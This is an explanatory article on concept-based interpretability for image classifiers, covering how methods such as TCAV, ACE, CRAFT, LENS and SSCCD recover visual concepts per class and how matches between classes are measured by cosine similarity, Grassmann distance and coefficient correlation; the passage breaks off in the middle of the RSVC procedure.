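# Shared visual concepts across object classes in image classifiers, and what a match between classes shows

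## How an image classifier represents a picture, and what counts as a concept

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and chooses one label for it from a fixed list. The network turns the pixels into long lists of numbers, which no person designed, and uses them to choose the label. Researchers in concept-based interpretability try to break these numbers into concepts, which are visual parts a person could recognise, such as a wheel, white fur or a book-like texture. They usually recover concepts from the images of one object class at a time. They can then compare classes, and some concepts from one class very closely resemble concepts from another.

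Such a match may mean that the network has learned one feature and uses it for both classes. This obvious interpretation combines several claims, and separating them requires some knowledge of how a classifier works.

### One photograph, from pixels to scores

The usual test bed is ImageNet, a benchmark for object recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was created. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, including "bookshop" and "library". All are nouns from the lexical database WordNet, and crowd workers supplied most of the labels (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016).

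*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, along with shallower and deeper versions, all trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Its input is a 224 × 224 pixel crop of a photograph, such as one of a bookshop, with three colour values for each pixel. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the crop. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel, with one response for each position. Later layers apply filters to the channels from the layer before, and the channels become more numerous and their grids coarser.

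| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid of positions | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Input crop | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| After average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |

Each block of layers within a stage adds its input back to its output (the "residual" design that gives the network its name) and then sets every negative number to zero, so all the numbers in the fifth stage are zero or positive.

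At that point the photograph has become 49 positions with 2,048 numbers each. The list of numbers at one position is an activation vector. It describes roughly one patch of the picture, such as the upper left shelves, and much of what surrounds it. Average pooling then takes the mean of each channel over the 49 positions, which gives a single activation vector for the whole photograph. This removes most of the information about location, because a strong response to spines adds the same amount to the average whether the shelves are on the left or the right.

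One layer remains. Each class *k* has its own list of 2,048 weights, w_k, and one constant, b_k. With a for the pooled activation vector, the score of the class is

logit_k = w_k · a + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. These raw scores are the logits. A final function, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because the last layer is linear and the pooling is a plain average, the bookshop logit also equals the average of 49 separate scores, one per position, plus the constant. Researchers can thus split the score exactly, by place or by any set of components that add up to the activation vector. No earlier layer offers this, which is one reason why so much concept work happens at the end of the network.

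### Why some reuse is likely before anyone looks

The classes "bookshop" and "library" have separate weights only in the last layer. The layer sizes that He and colleagues give imply that all 1,000 classes share about 23.5 million filter weights before the pooling, while about 2 million weights are class-specific. During training, an error on an image of any class changes the shared filters. A filter that responds to narrow vertical strips of colour can lower the error on both bookshops and libraries, even without a label for "rows of spines". If each class had its own features, the 2,048 channels would allow only about two per class.

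In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured which channels matter to which classes in VGG-16, an older network design, trained on 365 kinds of scene. They switched off single channels ("units") in the last convolutional layer and measured how much accuracy fell for each class. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units for this class cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all scene classes barely changed.

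With 20 units for each of 365 classes, 512 units had to fill 7,300 places, so some overlap between classes was unavoidable. More informatively, Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes fitted a nameable visual concept better than units important to one class or none. One unit located airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". A simple threshold on that unit separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

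This is evidence about single channels in a different network, and depth complicates it. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) observed that first-layer features, mostly edge-like filters and blobs of colour, suit almost any set of images, and that features must turn from general to specific by the last layer. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account of this change, in which activations of images from the same class gradually merge so that a linear layer can separate the classes, and different concepts blend in the process. ResNet-50's pooled layer is at the specific end. Reuse across classes is still likely there, but a vector recovered from bookshop images may represent a fair amount of "bookshop" as well as book spines.

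### Three things that go by the name "concept"

Papers use the word "concept" for a human idea, a visual pattern and a direction in activation space, and they switch between these meanings. In the bookshop photograph, the human idea is *book*, which also covers a closed volume seen from the front and a novel on a screen. The visual pattern is rows of coloured spines, which also appear on a shelf of boxed films. The direction is a list of 2,048 numbers.

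Published definitions of a concept differ. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) takes a concept to be an attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. For Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, it is a group of pixels that shows an important part of the object. The LENS Project is a website that displays the ten most important concepts of a ResNet-50 for each ImageNet class. Its method page, *LENS Method*, describes these concepts as "just vectors in the latent space" (another name for activation space). *Interpreto* (2025), a software library, defines concepts as interpretable features "used by the model", so its definition includes a claim about use.

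The algorithm outputs only the direction. To connect it with a visual pattern, a researcher looks at the image crops that score highest along it. To connect the pattern with a human idea, someone has to name what the crops have in common, and people do not always choose the same name. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, asked 30 people to describe sets of image segments, using one word per set. On average, 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

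A network may also represent one human idea with several directions. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision networks to see whether the step from two to three follows the same direction in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind of picture, they paired each "two" with a similar "three", subtracted the activation vectors and averaged the differences. In every network and every kind of picture, the resulting direction fitted held-out pairs better than chance. But a direction from one kind of picture beat chance on another kind in only 46.9% of cases, and in only 18.3% for the step from dry to wet. A search for similar vectors could therefore miss what a person would call the same concept. However, networks with stronger directions within each kind of picture also tended to have directions that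 carried over to other kinds.

Researchers look for directions rather than single channels because individual channels are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* concludes from this that neurons are not the natural unit of interpretation. A direction can combine many channels in fixed proportions, and a single channel is the special case of a direction with only one nonzero entry. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks store features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reject its strong form, in which every feature is a direction. Their counterexamples include days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and handwritten digits in the vision network DINOv2. Some researchers therefore allow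 a concept to be a subspace spanned by several directions, such as a plane. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A concept match is limited in the same way, because it applies only to one layer of one network and a chosen set of images.

### Concept activation vectors and the move away from labels

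Treating a direction as a concept goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). Its method was meant to explain a trained network in human terms, for example by measuring how much stripes matter to its prediction of "zebra". The user supplies pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The network turns both sets into activation vectors at some layer, and a linear classifier learns the boundary that best separates them. The vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. *ConEx* (2026) computes its vector more simply, by subtracting the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

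The second half of the method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), moves an image's activation vector a tiny step along the CAV and records whether the zebra logit rises. The logit's rate of change along the CAV is a directional derivative, the dot product of the logit's gradient and the CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this derivative is positive. At ResNet-50's pooled layer, the gradient is w_zebra for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The size of w_zebra · v, where v is the CAV, is more informative there.

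Any two sets of pictures will yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train the vector 500 times, with fresh random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one network, this test rejected "dotted" vectors that had scored high for zebras. A vector that passes may still capture something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes.

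To check the scores against a known answer, they also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Although both cabs and cucumbers had captions, tests on caption-free pictures suggested that all four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, but recognised cucumbers sometimes by the picture and sometimes by the caption. TCAV scores followed both patterns.

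TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thinks to specify. Ghorbani and colleagues object that each concept needs hand-labelled examples, that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, and that people may pick the wrong ones. When they applied an automatic method to a network trained on ImageNet, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball; 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. An analyst with a list of sensible concepts could easily have left jerseys out. Kim and colleagues had named automatic discovery as a next step, and the methods that followed recover concept vectors from a class's images without concept labels, though the resulting vectors are unnamed.

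### Similar vectors, the same pattern, the same use

To compare two concept vectors u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Length plays no part. For (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have one active channel in common out of two each, it is 0.5.

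Whether a cosine is high depends on the vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with many dimensions. Two vectors with 2,048 random entries of either sign typically have a cosine about 0.02 above or below zero. If every entry is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the cosine is about 0.75. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) note in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the concept vectors of all classes together usually outnumber the dimensions of the layer. Ten for each of 1,000 classes makes 10,000 vectors, which cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 2,048 dimensions. Kim and colleagues observed that the vectors of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often well short of perpendicular without being the same.

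Suppose a vector from bookshop images and a vector from library images have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Anyone can confirm that the vectors are similar by calculating this number, without looking at the images.

The library and bookshop vectors may still respond to different visual patterns. At a cosine of 0.8, a library vector of length 1 has a part of length 0.6 at right angles to the bookshop vector, and that part could determine which crops score highest. To test this, both vectors can be used to score the same crops, from these two classes and from others, and the highest-scoring crops for each can be compared.

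That the classifier uses them alike is a further claim, and it can fail even for identical vectors. Let v have length 1, and remove the concept from a picture by subtracting from the activation vector a its part along v, which is (a · v)v. At the pooled layer, the logit of class *k* then changes by exactly

−(a · v)(w_k · v)

The first factor measures how strongly the concept is present in the picture. The second depends on the class. For the same v, it can be large for "bookshop", small for "library" and negative for "fire engine". The LENS website therefore reports two cosines, one between pairs of concepts and one between a concept and a class's weights. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) argues more generally that finding a concept with a linear probe does not establish that the network uses it for its task, and that intervention is the stronger test.

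Huang and colleagues show a "white fur" concept that appears for both the white wolf and the Samoyed, a white dog. If the fur direction raises both logits by the same amount, it helps separate these animals from fire engines but not from each other. To test whether a concept helps separate two classes, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) subtracts the concept's direction from the activations and measures the change in the margin between the classes.

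## How concepts are recovered from the images of one class

To recover concepts without labels, researchers generally start with a set of images, usually from one class, and run them through the trained network whole, in pieces or position by position to collect activation vectors. An algorithm then searches for groups or directions that describe many of these vectors. The researchers' choices of pieces, layer and the form a concept may take affect which concepts two classes can be found to share.

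### ACE: clusters of image segments

ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, is the method that ranked jerseys above the ball for "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. For each class, they followed these steps:

1. Take 50 training images of the class. Divide each one into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, at three resolutions: 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to capture objects, and the finer ones parts and textures.
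2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, pad it with grey, and record its activation vector at one late layer.
3. Sort the activation vectors into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre. Drop clusters that have very few members or that come from only a few images, such as a patch of grass from a single photograph.
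5. Compute a CAV for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the positive examples, and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

ACE defines a concept as a cluster of image segments and computes the concept's vector only in the last step. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the linear classifier used in that step with a faster calculation, and finds that this calculation is suitable for ACE.

Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments, of which step 4 keeps at most 1,000. The surviving clusters look coherent to people. When 30 participants were asked to find the odd one out among six images, they answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. The clusters also affect the network's predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image, and for 20 of the 100 classes the network classified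 more than 80% of these collages correctly. Zebra skin was enough for the network to predict "zebra". Concepts that nearly identify a class are poor candidates for sharing across classes, and a ranking by importance may put them first.

Fel and colleagues object that ACE assigns each segment to only one cluster, so a segment that shows book spines on a wooden shelf has to count as either spines or wood. The grey padding may also distort the activation vectors. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, add that the segmentation does not depend on the network, so its borders may not correspond to anything the classifier uses, and that resizing discards information about scale.

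Ghorbani and colleagues note that their method, ACE, can return near-duplicate concepts. For one class it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similar scores, and they could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether they should be a single concept. This ambiguity also affects comparisons between classes, because a single "ocean" concept from a second class could match one of the three, all of them or none.

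### CRAFT: crops as sums of concepts

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) lets one piece of an image contain several concepts. Fel and colleagues want to explain the network, including its mistakes, so they start from all images that it assigns to the class, whatever their labels. For "bookshop", these may include photographs that ImageNet labels as libraries. The researchers cut random rectangular crops from the images and enlarge them to the input size. Modern networks often train on such crops, so using them avoids the artificial look of ACE's padded segments.

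Average pooling turns each crop into one activation vector. At ResNet-50's pooled layer, the vectors of *n* crops form a matrix A with *n* rows and 2,048 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation then searches for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

minimise ½ ‖A − UW‖² over all U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries, so the algorithm minimises the total squared error. Fel and colleagues use 25 concepts in all their experiments. W then has 25 rows of 2,048 numbers. Each row is a concept vector, and together the rows form the concept dictionary of the class. U has one row per crop, with 25 coefficients that give the strength of each concept in that crop. With W_j for row *j* of W, crop *i* becomes a weighted sum:

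A_i ≈ U_i1 W_1 + U_i2 W_2 + … + U_i25 W_25

Suppose a layer has only three channels, and the dictionary contains "spines" = (2, 1, 0) and "wood" = (0, 1, 3). A crop with coefficients 2 and 0.5 then has the activation vector 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 2.5, 1.5). K-means is a stricter version of this scheme, in which each row of U has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only be added together. The algorithm cannot represent a bare shelf as "average bookshop minus spines", which a method with negative coefficients could do. According to Fel and colleagues, the condition also tends to produce zeros in both matrices, so each crop contains few concepts and each concept involves few channels. The algorithm requires a layer without negative activations, such as ResNet-50's last stage.

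Finding the best U and W together is computationally intractable for matrices of this size, but finding either one is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two until the values settle. Fel and colleagues warn that the solution need not be unique. Some solutions differ only in scale, since doubling a row of W and halving the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged. These differences don't affect cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, but they do mean that a coefficient of 2 in one class's dictionary and a coefficient of 2 in another's are not on the same scale.

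With W fixed, a researcher can also compute coefficients for an image not used in the factorisation. Fel and colleagues did this for a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had classified as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. Similarly, one could describe library photographs with the bookshop dictionary and measure how much of each activation vector remains unexplained.

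Concepts blend in the last layers, which can leave a group of crops without an obvious common pattern. The "recursive" step in CRAFT's name addresses this. To split concept *j*, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activation vectors at an earlier layer, and factorises those vectors. For example, this divides a "parachute" concept into several sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested the step on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. They showed participants a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group suited it better. About three quarters of the experts' answers, and of the non-experts', favoured the sub-concept. In an odd-one-out test, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for the non-experts; the experts' rise from 70% to 75% was not statistically significant.

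Fel and colleagues also compared CRAFT with ACE by having participants study a classifier's predictions together with an explanation, then predict its answers on new images. A score of 1 means that participants did only as well as people who saw no explanation. When the explanation was just a list of class concepts, CRAFT scored 1.38 and ACE 1.15 for a classifier of huskies and wolves, and 1.12 and 1.05 for a classifier of leaves. For red foxes and kit foxes, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.78, and none of the other explanation methods in the comparison beat the baseline either. The fox task is perhaps the closest of the three to the case of bookshops and libraries, because the two classes look so similar. Even with a good list of concepts for a class, people may be unable to say how the network separates it from the class most like it.

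### LENS: one dictionary for each of 1,000 classes

The LENS Project, by Thomas Fel and Thomas Serre, applies CRAFT to every ImageNet class of a ResNet-50 and publishes one web page per class. It uses the last layer before the class scores, where the score is linear in the activation vector. Replacing that vector with its factorised version splits the logit of class *k* for image *i* into one term per concept:

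logit_k ≈ U_i1 (W_1 · w_k) + U_i2 (W_2 · w_k) + … + b_k

The importance figures on the site come from these terms. A concept with an importance of 30% contributes 30% of the summed logits over all the images that the network assigns to the class. Each page shows the class's ten concepts and a map of its images, with colours marking the most important concept in each image. A concept gets a colour only if it is the most important one in at least ten images.

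For each concept, the site also shows a synthetic image, which an optimisation method called MACO adjusts to activate the concept vector as strongly as possible. It is a useful supplement to the crops, which all come from photographs that the network assigns to one class. The top crops for a "bookshop" concept, for example, exclude photographs that the network classifies as toyshops, even if a crop from one would score higher. The synthetic image isn't limited to one class, but someone still has to interpret it.

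LENS factorises each class separately from the other 999, so nothing in the procedure pushes a vector from "bookshop" towards a vector from "library". If the two are close, this can reflect a feature of the network, the similarity of the two sets of photographs, or tendencies of the factorisation that affect every class. Concepts from different classes have to be compared afterwards, and the site's 10,000 concepts make almost 50 million such pairs.

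### Common directions with a ranking for each class

A different approach starts with one set of directions for the whole dataset, then looks for those that matter to each class. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, partly because CAVs for unrelated concepts can point in similar directions. They wanted concept vectors at right angles to one another, to keep the concepts as separate as possible.

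Singular value decomposition, applied to a matrix of the pooled activation vectors of all images, returns as many perpendicular directions as the layer has channels. It orders them by how much of the variation among the vectors each one accounts for. This order does not depend on the images' classes, and a direction that accounts for much of the variation may have little effect on the network's output.

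The ranking for a class *k* therefore uses a different quantity. For every image of the class, Graziani and colleagues multiply each activation by the gradient of the class's output with respect to it. The product is large only where a channel is active and the output is sensitive to it. They pool these products over positions, measure the result along each of the perpendicular directions and take the average over the class, which gives g_k. They then compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of the same measure over the images of all other classes, each with the output for its own class. The score of a direction is

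z_k = (g_k − m) / s

and the directions with the highest scores are the candidates for the class. A direction can rank high for both "bookshop" and "library" if it matters little elsewhere. One that matters equally to hundreds of classes will rank low for each of them, because the comparison with other classes cancels it out. The ranking thus favours patterns that are distinctive of one or a few classes over widely shared ones.

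A perpendicular direction can still be polysemantic, because a network can represent more features than a layer has perpendicular directions. Graziani and colleagues therefore collect the images with the highest coefficients for each selected direction, group them by hierarchical clustering and then k-means, and discard small clusters, for instance those with fewer than five images. They use the mean activation vector of each remaining cluster as a concept vector.

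In Inception-V3, the top direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. Clustering split it into one vector for the graphics of the police logo and another for dog fur. Without this refinement, a researcher might have reported that police vans and dogs share a concept. However, the refined vectors are cluster means, so they are no longer perpendicular.

### Concepts with several dimensions

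CRAFT and the method of Graziani and colleagues each represent a concept as a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that a single direction is too narrow for a concept with varied instances, such as basketball shirts in many colours. They define a concept as a linear subspace, such as the plane of all weighted sums of two directions.

Their method, SSCCD, works with the activation vectors of single positions, without crops or segments. The images can come from one class, several classes or the whole training set. From a random sample of these vectors, the algorithm tries to write each one as a weighted sum of a few of the others:

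φ_j ≈ c_1j φ_1 + c_2j φ_2 + …, with c_jj = 0

The condition c_jj = 0 prevents a vector from being used to reconstruct itself. If many vectors lie in one plane, any two that point in different directions can be combined to build a third. A vector's weights therefore tend to fall on other vectors in its subspace, even distant ones. K-means would miss these connections between distant vectors because it groups vectors by distance.

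After removing outliers and fitting the weights again, SSCCD uses the size of the weights between two vectors as the strength of their link. Spectral clustering, which finds tightly connected groups in a network, then sorts the vectors into clusters. Principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation within each cluster, and a rule of thumb determines how many to keep. The directions kept span the concept's subspace. To locate the concept in a new image, Vielhaben and colleagues measure the angle between the subspace and the activation vector at each position; a small angle means the concept is present there.

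For "basketball" in VGG-16, SSCCD found separate concepts for shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. Principal component analysis alone, which gives one direction per concept, produced less coherent regions and did not find the ball. This comparison favours subspaces, but it relies on visual inspection of image maps. It also omits non-negative factorisation, so we don't know whether CRAFT, which uses that method, would have had the same problems. Subspaces also make classes harder to compare, because two planes can share one direction and differ in the other, and a single cosine cannot describe this partial overlap.

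### Common dictionaries, where sharing is built in

There is little need to match vectors across classes if all classes share one dictionary of concept vectors. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) fit such a dictionary to images of every class in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They aim for a complete set of concepts, meaning that the concepts alone contain enough information to recover the classifier's decisions.

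To measure this, they take the dot product of each concept vector with the activation vector at each position and set low values to zero. A small additional network turns these concept scores back into activations, and the later layers of the original classifier, which stay fixed, predict a class from them. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with that of the unaltered classifier:

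completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of classifier − accuracy of guessing)

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts are enough to reach the original accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than a guess. Completeness is a property of the whole set. For example, if a label depends on whether an odd number of *m* independent features is present, all *m* together score 1, but any *m* − 1 of them score 0.

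Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept vectors and the small network together to make the correct predictions as likely as possible. One further term in the objective pulls each concept vector towards the image patches that resemble it most, and another pushes different concept vectors apart.

The completeness-aware method was first tested on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. From the image patches closest to each concept vector, users identified all five shapes for this method, but on average only 3.0 for a version of ACE, 3.75 for k-means and about 3.9 for principal component analysis. Because the correct shapes are known, this is a stronger test than most in the field, but the labels are logical combinations of shapes, which suits a method that optimises for prediction.

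On photographs, they used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes, and an Inception-V3 classifier with 90% accuracy. They fitted 70 concept vectors and then removed one of each pair whose dot product exceeded 0.95, which left 53. Several of these were important for more than one class:

| What the closest patches show | Classes for which the concept is important |
|---|---|
| Grass texture | Squirrel, rabbit, bobcat |
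| Oval head with large, round, black eyes | Rabbit, squirrel, weasel |
| More rectangular head | Bobcat, lion, leopard, tiger, antelope, gorilla |

The grass concept is not part of any animal, and Yeh and colleagues explain it by where squirrels, rabbits and bobcats appear in the photographs. CRAFT would have produced separate grass vectors for these three classes, and someone would have had to decide whether the vectors represent the same concept. In Yeh and colleagues' method, a single vector has an importance score for each class, and it counts as shared when several of these scores are high.

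Even so, the single vector is partly a product of the method. Using only 70 vectors for 50 classes and penalising similar ones favours merging patterns that differ only slightly, such as a mown lawn behind a rabbit and dry grass around a bobcat. Fitting a separate dictionary to each class tends towards the opposite error, because one feature of the network can come out as a slightly different vector in every class. A common dictionary doesn't entirely remove the matching problem either. Yeh and colleagues had to discard 17 of their 70 vectors as duplicates, using a cut-off of 0.95 that they chose themselves.

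*Bi-ICE* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) builds a common dictionary into the classifier itself. It replaces the last layer of a pretrained network with a module that has a fixed number of learnable concept vectors. The module compares every image patch with every concept vector and divides the patch's weight among the concepts. It then updates each concept vector based on the patches that gave it weight, and replaces each patch's description with a weighted mixture of concepts. A linear layer computes the class scores from these mixtures, so each score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts.

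For ImageNet, Hong and colleagues used 150 concept vectors for 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy with the module and 76.1% without it, so a network can evidently recognise 1,000 classes almost as well when they all draw on 150 common concepts. But the design forces classes to share concepts, since there are more classes than concepts. Hong and colleagues also trained the module with labelled images, so its concepts describe the modified network and are weak evidence about what the original ResNet-50 shares between classes. CRAFT and the completeness-aware method try to find that out without changing the classifier.

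### What each method fixes in advance

The methods differ in how much they settle before the first activation vector comes in.

| Method | Images | Source of each activation vector | Number of concepts in the experiments | Condition on the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | One class, by label | Padded segment | 25 clusters before pruning | One cluster per segment |
| CRAFT | One class, by prediction | Random crop | 25 | No negative entries |
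| Singular value decomposition with class ranking | All classes | Whole image | Varies with the clustering | Perpendicular before refinement |
| SSCCD | One class, several or all | One position | 5 | Subspace of any dimension |
| Completeness-aware method | All classes | One position | 70, then 53 | Penalty on similar vectors |
| Bi-ICE | All classes | One patch | 150 for ImageNet | Concepts must support classification |

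The layer a method uses affects the kind of concept it can find. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 for ACE and chose "mixed_8", because earlier layers group segments by texture and colour and later ones by object. For their ConceptExplainer system, Huang and colleagues ran ACE at an earlier layer, "mixed4c", with 10 clusters per class instead of 25. Cosine similarity between concept vectors from these two layers is not meaningful, because their entries refer to different channels. For the same reason, a sub-concept that CRAFT recovers from an earlier layer cannot be compared directly with a last-layer concept of another class.

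The pieces limit how local a concept can be. In VGG-16, an example from Yeh and colleagues, each of the 49 positions in the fifth convolutional stage responds to a 164 × 164 pixel square of a 224 × 224 image. A vector from the middle of a bookshelf can therefore also reflect the floor and the customers. Crops have clean edges, but their size determines whether a concept is more likely to capture a single spine, a row of spines or a whole aisle.

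The number of concepts controls how finely a method divides a class. Suppose that 25 concepts separate paperbacks from leather-bound volumes in "library", while 5 concepts for "bookshop" leave all books in one group. The two dictionaries would then divide books differently even if the network treated books identically in both classes. Using the same number for every class, as Fel and colleagues do, does not solve this problem, because some classes are more visually varied than others. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly suggest adjusting ACE's settings for each class, since natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes.

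Conditions such as non-negativity and orthogonality matter most when concepts are compared, because they restrict the possible cosine similarities. The directions from a singular value decomposition are all perpendicular, so before refinement, any two directions selected by different classes are either identical or perpendicular. CRAFT's vectors have no negative entries, so their cosines lie between 0 and 1, and any two vectors that use some of the same channels score above 0 whether or not they represent related patterns. The completeness-aware method penalises similarity between its vectors, which makes a high cosine between two of them less likely. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore stronger evidence of a common pattern under some of these methods than under others.

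## How a concept from one class is matched to concepts in other classes

Suppose a researcher has recovered one concept dictionary from bookshop images and another from library images. To match their concepts, the researcher needs a similarity measure that scores each pair and a rule for which scores count as matches. Researchers have used at least four kinds of measure, which compare different things.

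| Measure | What it compares | Possible values | Same layer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions of two concept vectors | −1 to 1, or 0 to 1 without negative entries | Yes |
| Grassmann distance | All the angles between two subspaces | 0 and above; small means similar | Yes |
| Correlation of coefficients | Strength of two concepts over the same images | −1 to 1 | No |
| Likeness of example images | Descriptions of the images by an outside network | −1 to 1 | No |

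Three short vectors can illustrate the measures. In a layer with only four channels, a bookshop concept might have the vector a = (3, 2, 0, 1), a library concept b = (2, 3, 0, 1) and a dog concept c = (0, 1, 3, 1).

### The angle between two concept vectors

The LENS Project compares its concepts by cosine similarity. For the bookshop and library concepts, this gives

cos(a, b) = (3×2 + 2×3 + 0×0 + 1×1) / (√14 × √14) = 13/14 ≈ 0.93

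or an angle of about 22°. The bookshop and dog concepts have a cosine of 3 / (√14 × √11) ≈ 0.24, which is an angle of 76°. For the library and dog concepts, the cosine is 0.32.

Cosine similarity needs no images beyond those that produced the dictionaries, and it takes little compute, since a single matrix multiplication gives the cosines for all 50 million pairs of LENS concepts. But it reduces the comparison to one number. The 22° between a and b comes entirely from the first two channels. If one of them responds to glossy covers and the other to dark bindings, the difference could matter to a classifier that has to separate bookshops from libraries, yet the cosine would be the same if both channels responded to wood. The fourth channel adds 1 to all three dot products, which is a third of the total for the bookshop and dog concepts. Channels that are active for most classes inflate cosines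 between unrelated concepts in the same way.

### The Grassmann distance between subspaces

A single cosine is not enough for Vielhaben and colleagues, whose method, SSCCD, represents a concept as a subspace. They use principal angles instead. To find these for two subspaces A and B, take the direction in A and the direction in B that lie closest together. The angle between them is θ₁. Then search again among the directions perpendicular to the ones already taken, which gives θ₂, and continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In symbols,

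cos θ_i = max (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), over x in A and y in B

where x must be perpendicular to the directions already taken from A, and y to those already taken from B. The Grassmann distance combines the angles, measured in radians:

d(A, B) = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_m²)

with *m* the dimension of the smaller subspace. For single directions, only θ₁ remains, so the distance is 0.38 between the bookshop and library concepts and 1.33 between the bookshop and dog concepts. Sign plays no part, because a vector and its opposite lie on the same line. Their cosine is −1, but their Grassmann distance is 0.

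The sum can hide partial overlap between subspaces. Two planes that share one direction and are perpendicular in the other have angles of 0° and 90°, and a distance of 1.57. Two planes that share no direction and have two angles of about 64° are also 1.57 apart, as are two perpendicular lines. The separate angles would distinguish these cases.

Vielhaben and colleagues point out that the distance works for subspaces of any dimension. This is useful because SSCCD lets the dimension vary from concept to concept. However, the distance can be 0 even when one concept covers patterns that the other does not. This happens if the bookshop concept is the plane that contains both a and b, and the library concept is the line through b. The largest possible distance also grows with *m*, from 1.57 for lines to 2.22 for planes and 3.51 for five-dimensional subspaces, so the same distance can indicate a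 closer match between large subspaces than between small ones.

### The correlation of coefficients over the same images

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) present RSVC, a method for finding out which concepts two networks have in common. They cannot use angles, because the channels of one network have no fixed relation to those of another and may differ in number. Their method therefore compares how strongly the concepts respond to the same images. For a given class, it works as follows:

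1. For each network, build a CRAFT dictionary of ten concepts from image patches.
2. Pool the patches from both networks and run all of them through each network.
3. With each dictionary fixed, compute the coefficients of its concepts for every patch.
4. Correlate the coefficients of each concept from one network with those of each concept from the other.

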